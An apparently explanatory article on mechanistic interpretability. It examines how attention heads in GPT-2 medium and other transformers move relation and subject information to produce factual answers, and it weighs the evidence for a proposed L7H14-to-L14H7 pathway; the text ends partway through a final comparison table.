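# Causal roles of attention heads between relation and answer in transformer language models

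## How a transformer completes a factual sentence

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in almost all of today's large language models. It takes text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Given the prompt "The official language of France is", a model that learned the fact in training ranks "French" at or near the top. The prompt supplies the subject (France) and the relation (official language), and the model has to produce the answer (French).

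Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, and simple facts like this one are among their standard test cases. Much of their work concerns attention heads, the components that carry information from one word of the prompt to another. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the France prompt to study GPT-2 medium, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 24 layers with 16 heads each and is tiny by current standards, which makes it practical to analyse.

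### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. The prompt "The official language of France is" splits into six tokens, one per word. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector (1,024 numbers in GPT-2 medium), and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sentence. The model then passes one vector per position through its layers. It predicts the next token from the vector at the final position, which is that of "is".

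Each layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feedforward network. Neither replaces the vector it receives; both add to it. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

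where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the combined output of the layer's heads and $m_i^{\ell}$ the output of its MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing itself, and components affect one another only by adding to it and reading from it. "Reading" here means multiplying the stream by a matrix of learned weights, which picks out some directions in the vector and ignores others. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream until a later component cancels it. A head in layer 7 can therefore pass something to a head in layer 14 even if nothing in the layers between touches it. Two heads in the same layer cannot affect each other at all, since both read the stream before either has added to it.

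An MLP applies the same nonlinear function separately at each position, so at the final position it can use only what the residual stream there already contains. The embedding of "is" contains nothing about France. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, so any information about France or official languages at the final position came through a head. An MLP may then do much of the computation that produces the answer. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied prompts such as "The capital of France is" in GPT-2 small. They report that two heads bring the country's name to the final position, and a later MLP then pushes the stream towards "Paris".

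### What one attention head computes

At each position a head weighs up the positions available to it and brings something over from them. It starts by computing three vectors from the residual stream, each with its own weight matrix:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The query $q_i$ comes from the position that is receiving information. The key $k_j$ and the value $v_j$ come from a position that might supply it. The match between query and key sets the attention weight, and the weights decide how the values mix:

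$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors (64 in GPT-2 medium), and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. The output matrix $W_O$ then expands the mixed value to the full width of the stream, and the head adds the result $h_i$ to the stream at position $i$. If a head at the final position gives "France" a weight of 0.9, its output there will usually be close to the result of applying $W_V$ and $W_O$ to the vector at "France".

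The term $M_{ij}$ is the causal mask. It equals zero when position $j$ is the same as $i$ or earlier, and minus infinity when $j$ comes later. Minus infinity makes the attention weight exactly zero, so each position can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. During training, this keeps the model from copying the token it has to predict. The mask also makes word order matter. In "The official language of France is", the relation words precede the subject, so by the middle layers the vector at "France" may already contain information about languages. In a prompt that begins "France has the official language", the relation comes after the subject and cannot affect the vector at "France". The final position can draw on the whole prompt in either case.

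Geva and colleagues set extra entries in the mask to minus infinity, cutting the final position off from chosen tokens for a run of consecutive layers, in the largest GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. Cutting it off from the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the other tokens, which they treat as the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the largest drop came from cuts at earlier layers. They infer that early MLPs add facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token, the relation then reaches the final position, and later heads use it to extract the right fact. The order of the effects suggests this sequence, since a head can only affect what comes after it. But each cut disabled the link for every head in several layers at once (nine in GPT-2), so the experiment cannot identify which head supplied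 what.

The equations also show that a head has two separate parts: $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the attention weights, which determine the positions the head attends to, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ appear only in what it copies from those positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record every attention weight, then run again with those weights frozen. If the model has heads but no MLPs, and normalisation is ignored, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

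The separation between where a head looks and what it copies causes mistakes. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay", because what it copies from "keep" cannot depend on the word it is copying to. Deeper models can get around some of this because an earlier head's output can enter a later head's query or keys and change where that head looks, or enter its values and change what it copies.

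### From the residual stream to a word

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the vector is a sum of component outputs, each logit is a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the share of a component $c$ in the score of token $w$ as

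$$\mathrm{DLA}_c(w) = h^{c} \cdot u_w$$

where $h^c$ is what the component wrote at the final position and $u_w$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for token $w$. This is direct logit attribution.

In a made-up example, the residual stream has only two numbers. The first stands for "is a language" and the second for "has to do with France". The unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for "French", (1, 0) for "Arabic" and (0, 1) for "Paris". Head A attends to "official language" and writes (2, 0) to the residual stream. Head B attends to "France" and writes (0, 2). An MLP writes (1, 0).

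| Component | "French" | "Arabic" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Head B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MLP | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total logit | 5 | 3 | 2 |

If these were the only tokens in the vocabulary, "French" would get a probability of 84%. Head A alone would leave "French" tied with "Arabic", and head B alone would leave it tied with "Paris".

Real models seem to do something similar. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied mainly Pythia-2.8b, an open research model. They found some heads that promote facts about the subject regardless of the question, and other heads and MLPs that promote many possible answers to the question regardless of the subject. The correct answer scores highest because both groups promote it. Chughtai et al. also split each head's attribution by source token, which is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions.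 *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same decomposition to trace a relation back to particular words.

Before unembedding, the model rescales the final vector according to its overall size (layer normalisation), so the contributions add up exactly only if one holds that scale fixed. Adding the same amount to every token's logit changes no probability, so researchers often attribute the difference between two tokens' logits, such as "French" minus "Arabic". Head A in the example contributes nothing to this difference.

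### The model as a causal graph

Direct logit attribution divides the logits from a completed run into contributions from each component. To learn how the components depend on one another, researchers change something inside the model and run it again. For these experiments, they treat the network as a causal graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. An edge joins two nodes when the output of one forms part of the input of the other.

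Because everything passes through the residual stream, the graph contains almost every possible edge. Yao and colleagues note that in GPT-2 medium the only missing edges are those between heads in the same layer. The graph has 410 nodes and about 81,000 edges, counting one edge per pair. Since an edge joins any two heads in different layers, showing that one affects the other requires evidence that information travels along the edge and that the later head responds to it.

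An intervention sets a node to a value the experimenter chooses and recomputes every later node. Ferrando and colleagues write the result as $f(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h^c = \tilde{h}))$, using the "do" notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for causal reasoning. The new value $\tilde{h}$ might be zero, an average over many prompts, or the same head's output on "The capital city of France is". If the logit of "French" changes, the node made a difference for that prompt and that replacement. The experimenter can repeat the identical run with only one quantity changed, which few sciences allow. But the change spreads through all the nodes that depend on the altered one, and separating direct effects from those that pass through other components takes further technique.

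### Containing, contributing and influencing

Three claims about a head are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that its output contains information about the relation, that the head contributes to the answer, and that it influences another head.

A head's output contains the relation if researchers can recover the relation from it, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. Ferrando and colleagues point out that an accurate probe shows a correlation but gives no evidence that the model uses what the probe finds. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that what probes can recover and what affects the prediction can differ in image models that count objects. Probes could recover the count from certain last-layer vectors, but replacing those vectors did not affect the prediction. Replacing middle-layer vectors flipped the prediction,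 even though probes recovered little from them.

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports a starker contrast in models that infer a task from examples in the prompt: 100% probe accuracy, but 0% success at transferring the task by changing one position. Transfer succeeded when the experimenters changed nearly all the relevant positions together, so the model was using information spread across them. Neither result concerns factual recall, where the balance may differ, but they are reason enough not to assume that a model uses information just because a probe can detect it.

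Direct logit attribution measures what a head contributes directly to the output, but not its influence on other heads. In the toy example, suppose head A sits in an earlier layer than head B, and B's attention to "France" depends partly on what A wrote. Without A, B writes only (0, 1). Removing A then lowers the logit of "French" from 5 to 2, a loss of 3, although A's attribution in the table is only 2. The table would be the same if B did not depend on A. A head could also write nothing along the direction of any word, and so have zero attribution, but still change where a later head attends.

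Observing the two heads over many prompts would not show whether A affects B, since they might rise and fall together because both respond to the word "language". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the general point that a correlation fits a common cause as well as it fits a direct one, and that only an intervention can tell these apart. The intervention also has to match the claim. If removing A makes "French" less likely, that shows A matters to the answer, but testing whether A matters to B requires changing A and measuring B.

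The relation in a prompt appears to affect which heads read the subject. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that changing the relation changes how much each head attends to the subject's last token. Disabling the heads most sensitive to the relation also hurt the correct answer more than disabling random heads with matched contributions. These results don't show which earlier components carry the relation to those heads. Yao and colleagues suggest that in GPT-2 medium, L7H14 (head 14 in layer 7, counting both from zero) activates L14H7, but they call this unconfirmed. The more general question is whether a head that reads the relation causes a later head to deliver the answer.

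## A proposed pathway from relation to answer in GPT-2 medium

The suggestion that L7H14 activates L14H7 came from a search by Yao and colleagues for knowledge circuits. A knowledge circuit consists of the components and edges in the model's causal graph that the model needs to produce a given fact. Earlier work had mostly looked for where a model stores a fact, usually in the MLPs. Yao and colleagues tested edges because they wanted to follow information from one component to the next.

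### Finding a circuit by removing edges

They began with the full graph of GPT-2 medium and removed its edges one at a time. Removing an edge means replacing the sender's contribution to the receiver's input with zero, while every other component still receives that contribution. The model then runs to the end. The edge's score is the resulting fall in the log-probability of the answer:

$$S(e) = \log \mathcal{G}(o \mid s, r) - \log\, (\mathcal{G}/e)(o \mid s, r)$$

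Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the model, $\mathcal{G}/e$ is the model without the edge $e$, and $s$, $r$ and $o$ are the subject, relation and answer. The edge is left out if the score falls below a threshold $\tau$ and restored otherwise. Yao and colleagues tried low thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. For example, if the logarithms are natural and the model gives "French" a probability of 50%, an edge is kept at a threshold of 0.01 when removing it lowers that probability to 49.5%.

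The procedure goes through every edge in topological order, the order in which components depend on one another. It tests each edge on the graph left by earlier removals, so an edge's score depends on when it is tested. If two early heads give L14H7 the same information, removing the first edge tested does little harm because the second still supplies that information. The procedure therefore removes the first edge but has to keep the second, which is now the only source. As a result, the finished circuit shows only one of the two heads sending this information to L14H7.

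The rule also discards any edge with a negative score, meaning one whose removal makes the answer more likely. The replacement value, zero, is one that a head in the intact model rarely outputs, so some of the measured damage may come from the unusual input itself.

### How well the circuits work alone

If a circuit contains what the model needs for a fact, it should produce the fact without the rest of the model. Yao and colleagues tested this for 14 relations. For each relation, they built a circuit from a validation set of facts the model already got right, then ran the circuit alone on a test set of other facts. They counted a fact as correct if the answer was among the ten most likely next tokens, a measure called Hit@10. This measure is lenient because the answer "French" would count as correct even if nine other languages ranked above it.

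| Relation | Edges in circuit | Full model, validation | Circuit, validation | Full model, test | Circuit, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's language | 329 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Country's capital | 451 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Landmark's country | 278 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Person's native language | 92 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 433 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
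| First letter of a word | 432 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Average of all 14 | – | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The largest of the 14 circuits has 573 edges, under 1% of the roughly 81,000 in the full graph, yet on average the circuits keep about three quarters of the model's validation score. Random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 on every relation. This baseline is easy to beat, because a model that has lost 99% of its connections at random will hardly ever work. The comparison shows that the choice of edges matters, but not that the descriptions of what those edges do are correct.

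The averages combine very different results across relations. On the test sets, the circuit scored higher than the full model on five relations, the same on five and lower on four. For the colour inside a fruit, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.20 even on the facts used to build the circuit. Many small losses may explain this, since each removal causes a loss below the threshold but the procedure makes tens of thousands of removals. Where a circuit did better than the full model, Yao and colleagues suggest that other components had been adding noise. The scoring rule makes such gains more likely because it removes edges that work against the right answer.

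The result for countries' languages matters most here, but it is hard to interpret. The full model scores only 0.16 on the test set, yet another table in the same paper shows GPT-2 medium answering correctly, also by Hit@10, for all 24 countries in the dataset. The same table shows correct answers for all 24 capitals, where the test score is 0.00. Yao and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. They do mention sampling the data differently from the dataset's creators, who put worked examples in their prompts, and this may be part of the reason. The test set is also very small. If the 24 countries were split evenly, 12 would be left for testing, and scores of 0.16 and 0.75 would correspond to two and nine countries.

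These scores are only indirect evidence about the France circuit, because each circuit in the table comes from a whole validation set, while the France circuit appears to come from the single fact that France's official language is French.

### The circuit for France

Yao and colleagues first tracked the answer to "The official language of France is" by multiplying the residual stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix after each layer, as if the model ended there. "French" rises gradually in rank through the early and middle layers and reaches first place after the MLP in layer 17 (MLP17). Its probability continues to rise after that.

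In the circuit, three heads have edges into MLP17: L14H13, L14H7 and L15H0. To work out what a head does, Yao and colleagues looked at which tokens it attends to and projected its output to the vocabulary, a close relative of direct logit attribution. L14H13 attends to the relation, and its output favours "language" and "Language", so they class it as a relation head. L14H7 attends from the final position to "France", which makes it a mover head. Their discussion gives no role to L15H0. (A caption in the paper puts L15H0 in the 15th layer but MLP12 in the 13th, so it counts layers in two ways. The editing experiments run from layer 0 to layer 23, which fits counting from zero.)

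L14H7 seems to do more than copy the country's name to the final position. Its output already favours "French", and the circuit includes an edge from L14H7 straight to the model's output. In Lv and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small, by contrast, the answer appears only at a later MLP. Yao and colleagues also point out that "France" has a probability near zero at the final position throughout these layers. They conclude that L14H7 extracts the answer from the vector at "France", much as Geva and colleagues had proposed. L14H7's output is stronger evidence for this than the low probability of "France", because the vector at the final position could still contain information about the country without making "France" a likely next word.

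On this account MLP17 combines what the heads supply and moves "French" to the top. Two more heads, L18H14 (a relation head) and L20H6 (a mover head), then raise it further.

### The proposed link from L7H14 to L14H7

L14H7 might write "French" whenever it reads "France", whatever the question. If its output does depend on the question, it must receive information that the question is about a language and not, say, a capital. L14H13 can't supply that information because it is in the same layer, so it would have to come from an earlier head.

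Yao and colleagues traced the circuit back from L14H7 and report that this head is "predominantly activated by L7H14". They class L7H14 as a relation head, and its output favours several language tokens, such as "Arabic". They suggest that L7H14 may act as a signal that activates the mover head, but say this hypothesis needs further investigation.

"Arabic" is a language but a wrong answer for France, so L7H14 seems to write something about languages in general, as one would expect of a relation signal. This reading is less secure than the one for L14H7 because L7H14 is in the first third of the network. The unembedding matrix fits the last layer's output, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that using it on earlier components can mislead.

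The paper does not define "activated". It could mean that L14H7 attends more strongly to "France", that it writes a larger vector, or that it writes "French" where it would otherwise have written "Paris". Yao and colleagues do not report L14H7's attention or output with L7H14 removed, or a score for the edge between the two heads. "Predominantly" implies a comparison with L14H7's other inputs. The earlier layers contain 224 heads and 14 MLPs, and L14H7 also receives the embeddings. If the comparison used the pruned circuit, L7H14 may look dominant partly because the procedure had already removed other heads that supply the same information.

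The text does not specify whether the path from L7H14 to L14H7 is a single edge. The simplified diagram of the France circuit uses dashed arrows to skip over intermediate connections, and six layers lie between the two heads, so the information could also pass through other components. If a direct edge survived the pruning, it would be causal evidence that L14H7 uses L7H14's output, at least in the pruned model and with zero as the replacement. Cutting that edge changes only L14H7's input, so any drop in the probability of "French" must come through L14H7's response. The effect could be as small as the threshold allows. The edge also would not show whether L7H14 changes where L14H7 attends or what it copies, because the cut, as the paper describes it, applies to the head's whole input.

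The steps of the pathway therefore rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| "French" leads after MLP17 | Measured, by projecting the residual stream after each layer |
| L14H13 and L14H7 affect the answer through MLP17 | Measured, by removing edges |
| L14H13 attends to the relation and writes "language" | Measured, from its attention and its projected output |
| L14H7 attends to "France" and writes "French" | Measured in the same way |
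| MLP17 combines the relation with the answer | Inferred from its inputs and the rise of "French" |
| L7H14 is the main input that activates L14H7 | Reported from tracing the circuit, with no figures |
| L7H14 works as a signal to L14H7 | Hypothesis |

The paper's definition of a relation head can obscure these differences. It defines one as a head that attends to the relation and produces tokens that "guide the behavior of the following components". Attention patterns and projected outputs can support the first two parts of this definition, but not the claim that the tokens guide later components. Other researchers define relation heads more narrowly.

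### Removing a mover head and a relation head

Yao and colleagues also show how removing a head changes the model's ten most likely next tokens. Removing a mover head makes "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" more likely, so the model still favours languages but distinguishes less clearly between them. Removing a relation head makes words such as "a" and "that" more likely, which could follow almost any sentence. This fits a division of labour in which the mover head supplies the subject's part of the answer and the relation head supplies the relation's part.

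The panels are labeled only "ablating mover head" and "ablating relation head". The paper does not name the heads or give the number of prompts. The surrounding text discusses the France example, so the figure probably shows that one prompt, and the mover head is probably L14H7. The relation head could be L14H13, L7H14 or L18H14. If it was L14H13 or L18H14, the result is not evidence for or against the hypothesis, because neither head can affect L14H7.

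Even if it was L7H14, the figure shows only the model's predictions. "A" and "that" could rise in those predictions because L7H14 itself no longer promotes language words, without any change in L14H7.

Another experiment in the paper records how a mover head responds to a change on the subject's side of the process. Yao and colleagues used ROME, which edits a fact by altering the weights of one MLP, to add to GPT-2 medium the fact that Intel created the Platform Controller Hub. Before the edit, the mover head L15H3 attended to "Controller" and wrote "controller". Afterwards, its output favoured "Intel". So what a mover head writes can depend on what an earlier MLP has written at the subject's position. The paper has no matching experiment that changes a relation head's output without changing the subject and records how the mover head responds.

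### What L7H14 might be signalling

L7H14 also appears in the circuit for "official currency". Yao and colleagues speculate that such reused heads are "topic heads", which respond to a broad subject area rather than a single task. L7H14 might then signal to later heads that the prompt requires a fact about a country, while other components specify a language or a currency.

A simpler possibility is that the head responds to the word "official", or to the phrasing the prompts share, since the paper's prompts for the two relations begin "The official language of" and "The official currency of". Its output on the France prompt counts somewhat against this, because "Arabic" has more to do with languages than with official things. Its output on a currency prompt would help to decide. If it favours words such as "dollar", the head transmits the particular relation. If it still favours languages,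 or nothing recognisable, the head does something else. The paper reports only that the head is in both circuits.

The difference matters in a failure that Yao and colleagues describe. Given "The official currency of Malaysia is called", GPT-2 medium builds up support for both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" in the earlier layers. The mover head L15H10 then picks out "Malaysian", and later layers do not fully correct the mistake. A signal for "currency" might help a mover head choose between the two words, but a signal that meant only "a fact about a country" would not. Yao and colleagues do not examine whether L7H14 affects L15H10, and they acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that why these components activate "is still opaque".

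### Later work

A brief literature search found no published test of the link between L7H14 and L14H7, though one may exist. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), a follow-up from the same research group, uses the same three types of head: mover, relation and a mixture of the two. It defines a relation head by where the head attends and which relation-related tokens it extracts, but no longer mentions guiding later components. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) intervenes on the values of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads to find those that move information, but its task is completing syllogisms.

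*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) had already applied a suitable method, path patching, to GPT-2 medium. It studied prompts in which two people appear, one of them is named again, and the model has to supply the other name. Head L19H1 attends to the repeated name and makes the model less likely to predict it. To find out what directs that attention, the researchers changed what earlier heads passed to L19H1's query and measured the effect on the prediction. L16H0, L18H2 and L18H9 stood out, and they were mostly not the heads that direct the model's other mover heads. Different mover heads in GPT-2 medium can evidently be directed by different earlier heads, so even a confirmed link between L7H14 and L14H7 would not automatically extend to L20H6 or L15H10.

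## What makes an attention head a relation head

Yao and colleagues class both L14H13 and L7H14 as relation heads, based on where the heads attend and which words their outputs favour. Other researchers use this or a similar name for heads that pass quite different tests. Some require a head to raise the answer's score using information from the relation tokens. Others require that a probe can recover the relation from the head's output, or that the output makes a model carry out the task. A head can pass one of these tests and fail the rest, so the label means little unless the test is stated.

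### Attention to the relation tokens

The simplest test uses the attention weights at the final position. If a head gives "official language" most of its weight and "France" very little, it counts as reading the relation. The test takes very little compute because one run of the model produces the weights for every head.

But what the head adds to the residual stream also depends on the values at the tokens it attends to. Suppose a head gives "language" a weight of 0.8 and "France" a weight of 0.2. Suppose also that, with a weight of 1, the value at "language" would add 0.5 to the logit of "French", and the value at "France" would add 5. The head then adds 0.4 from "language" and 1 from "France", so most of its support for "French" comes from the subject even though it attends mostly to the relation.

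Some attention also has little to do with content. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reviews work on attention sinks, which are uninformative positions where heads place excess attention weight. The usual sink is the first token, which is "The" in the France prompt. Anyone who counts the whole phrase "The official language of" as the relation may therefore mistake an idle head for a relation head.

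### Contribution from the relation tokens

Chughtai and colleagues define relation heads by what they contribute to the answer, using their split of direct logit attribution by source token:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_h(w) = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(v_j W_O)\cdot u_w$$

Here $i$ is the final position and $w$ is the correct answer. They add up the terms for the relation tokens and, separately, the terms for the subject tokens, then average each sum over all prompts with the same relation. A head is a relation head for that relation if

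$$\frac{\text{average contribution from relation tokens}}{\text{average contribution from subject tokens}} > 10$$

A subject head has the opposite imbalance, and a mixed head falls between the two. The made-up head above has a ratio of 0.4, so it is a mixed head. Chughtai and colleagues applied the rule to 106 prompts, such as "Fact: England has the capital city of", that cover ten relations. They found all three types in Pythia-2.8b and in several other models, including GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2 medium.

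For capital cities, the top relation heads promote a range of cities without favouring the right one. They promote some cities more than others, but these differences hardly change with the country in the prompt. Patching the top few relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which Chughtai and colleagues take as further evidence that the output of these heads does not depend on the subject. Their preliminary results suggest that it depends more on the subject in larger models.

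They call the boundary of ten "somewhat arbitrary", but in their plots it cleanly separates subject heads from relation heads. Attention patterns mostly agree with this classification, even though the rule does not use them. Attention is therefore a reasonable shortcut for classifying heads at the two extremes, but it is less reliable for mixed heads.

The ratio has two limitations that matter for a head like L7H14. If a head only redirected later heads, both contributions would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. The ratio also ignores the sign of the contributions. A head that contributes –2 from the relation and –0.1 from the subject scores 20 and passes, even though it suppresses the answer.

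Like the attention test, the split by source token works best when information stays where it entered the prompt. Chughtai and colleagues put the subject first, so the relation tokens can absorb information about it. They think this explains why mixed heads often favour the right answer even in the part of their output that comes from the relation tokens. In the France prompt the relation comes first, so the split would count a head that picked up "language" from the vector at "France" as reading the subject.

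### Recovering the relation with a probe

A head's output might contain the relation without contributing to the answer's logit. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Nicholas Popovič and Michael Färber looked for the relation directly in the outputs of heads, using four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They showed each model a sentence with the subject and answer blanked out, followed by the same sentence filled in up to the answer. One sentence describes a woman as the mother of a person whose name is blank, and the relation is "child". They recorded the heads' outputs at the position just before the answer.

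Their probe is a linear classifier. In the main experiment it learns from five examples of each of five relations and then has to sort new examples among the five, so guessing would score 20%. Its inputs are individual numbers taken from the model's internal vectors, the 3,000 that look most informative for each relation. Accuracy depended heavily on which vectors supplied these numbers:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy across the four models |
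|---|---|
| Output of each head, kept separate | 90–91% |
| Combined output of the attention layer | 75–87% |
| Only what each head took from the subject's last token | about 65% |
| The same, added up over heads | about 60% |

Adding the heads together loses some of the information, which is a good reason to study them individually. The drop to 65% suggests that much of the information identifying the relation reaches the final position from tokens other than the subject. The result is still far above chance, which may be because the subject itself suggests the relation (if the subject is a river, the relation is unlikely to be "child") or because the vector at the subject already contains information from the rest of the sentence. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

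It would be a mistake to read 91% as a score for any one head, because a single probe drew on many heads at once. To divide the credit, Popovič and Färber calculate a score for each head:

$$\mathrm{HeadScore}(h) = \sum_{m \in h} \Delta W_m\, x_m$$

The $x_m$ are the probe's inputs from head $h$. $\Delta W_m$ is the probe's weight on $x_m$ for the relation it predicted, minus a weighted average of its weights on $x_m$ for the other relations. Popovič and Färber warn that these scores explain the probe's decision, not the language model's computation.

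### Making the model carry out the task

A causal test inserts a head's output into a run where the model lacks the relation and checks whether the right answer becomes more likely. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* on tasks that the prompt demonstrates by example. For capitals, the prompt might list several countries with their capitals and end with a new country. The corrupted version shuffles the answers, so the examples no longer demonstrate any relation.

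They first average a head's output at the final position over many intact prompts for task $t$, which gives $\bar{h}^t$. Then they run a corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$, replace that head's output with the average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(h) = f(\tilde{p} \mid h := \bar{h}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Todd and colleagues averaged each head's causal indirect effect (CIE) over prompts and tasks, then selected the ten of GPT-J's 448 heads with the highest averages. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The prompts contain no words that name the relation, so attention to such words can't be measured.

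The sum of the ten average outputs is the task's function vector. Adding it to the residual stream at the final position, about a third of the way through GPT-J, had a large effect:

| Prompt | GPT-J alone | With function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with shuffled answers (six tasks) | 39% | 91% |
| No examples (six tasks) | 6% | 58% |
| 'The word "x", means' (antonyms) | 2% | 55% |
| "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" (antonyms) | 2% | 53% |

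In the last row, the prompt is a plain-language request for a synonym, but GPT-J produces the antonym about half the time when the vector is added. The output of these heads can therefore override the relation stated in the prompt.

Two other results bear on the idea that a relation head sends a signal. The function vector's effect falls sharply when it is added at late layers. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers computation in later layers rather than simply adding to the right answer's logits. They also projected function vectors to the vocabulary and often found words of the kind the task produces, much as L7H14's output favours "Arabic", but a vector rebuilt from those words alone was not enough to reproduce the original's effect. The readable words in a head's output may therefore be a by-product, with the effective part of the signal elsewhere in the vector.

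The France prompt names its relation in words and gives no examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the extraction procedure to arbitrary task prompts, so the method does not depend on examples. The relation does not have to appear in text either. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) used the same selection to find heads that respond to relations between objects in images, such as "above" or "carrying".

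All these experiments measure the answer. They show that a head's output can supply the relation, but not which later components respond to it.

### Heads that pass one test and fail another

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared heads' causal effects with how consistently the heads encode a concept across prompt formats. They collected 1,050 prompts covering seven concepts, including antonyms and translation, in three formats: examples in English, examples in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. They ranked every head in four Llama and Qwen models first by the causal effect that Todd and colleagues defined. They then ranked the heads by how well the similarity between a head's outputs for two prompts matched whether those prompts shared a concept, regardless of format.

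In all four models, the five most influential heads and the five with the most consistent encoding had no heads in common. The top 20 in each ranking shared between zero and four heads. The top 100 shared between 6 and 39, so the rankings are not unrelated. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, they shared 28, while two random sets of 100 would share about ten. Still, choosing heads by how consistent their encoding is would miss almost all of the most influential ones.

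The heads with the largest causal effects encode the format along with the concept. In one test, Opiełka and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 70B give the opposite of "salty". A vector built from these heads on multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 percentage points. A vector built from the consistent heads on the same prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. So the consistent heads can affect the output too, although their effects were usually smaller when the formats matched.

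Decodable heads may still be useful candidates. Letting a probe recover the relation within one format is a much easier requirement than staying the same across formats, and the causal heads might well meet it. But the comparison undermines the assumption that the model relies on the head with the cleanest representation of a relation.

Causal tests can also miss heads that respond to the task but favour the wrong answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three small Pythia models four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule, and a fifth pair to label. He selected heads whose direct contribution depended on the labels, then changed the rule and measured each head's direct effect on the choice between A and B. Across six combinations of model and rule family, heads supported the right label in 54 cases and opposed it in 27. Setting the opposing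 heads to zero improved accuracy in every combination, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

In one combination, removing the supporting heads of Pythia-410M lowered its preference for the right label by 0.25 in log-probability, removing the opposing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both barely changed it. An experimenter who tested only the whole group would have concluded that it had no effect. Todd and colleagues keep the heads with the highest positive effects, which excludes opposing heads.

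Wang chose his candidates partly by direct logit attribution, so they are not exactly the heads that Todd and colleagues would have chosen. Pythia-410M also got only 54.6% right in that combination before any intervention, slightly better than a coin toss. A model may have fewer heads that push it toward a wrong answer when it knows the facts well.

His results also include a case in which attention did not match contribution. The opposing heads attended less to the example labels than the supporting heads did, and more to the comma and space that preceded each label. But in 20 of the 27 cases, the examples and the query accounted for more of the head's contribution than the formatting and the start of the text.

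A successful transplant also does not establish which heads are relation heads. Adler and colleagues chose heads by how much their outputs differed from those predicted by their average attention, a measure that involves no intervention. Function vectors from these heads transferred about as well as those from causally selected heads. Good transfer shows that the combined vector specifies the task, but ranking heads by causal effect is evidently not the only way to find heads that produce such a vector.

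### The two heads in GPT-2 medium

The published evidence on L14H13 and L7H14 covers only part of these four tests:

| Test | L14H13 | L7H14 |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to the relation | Yes, on the France prompt | Implied by its label |
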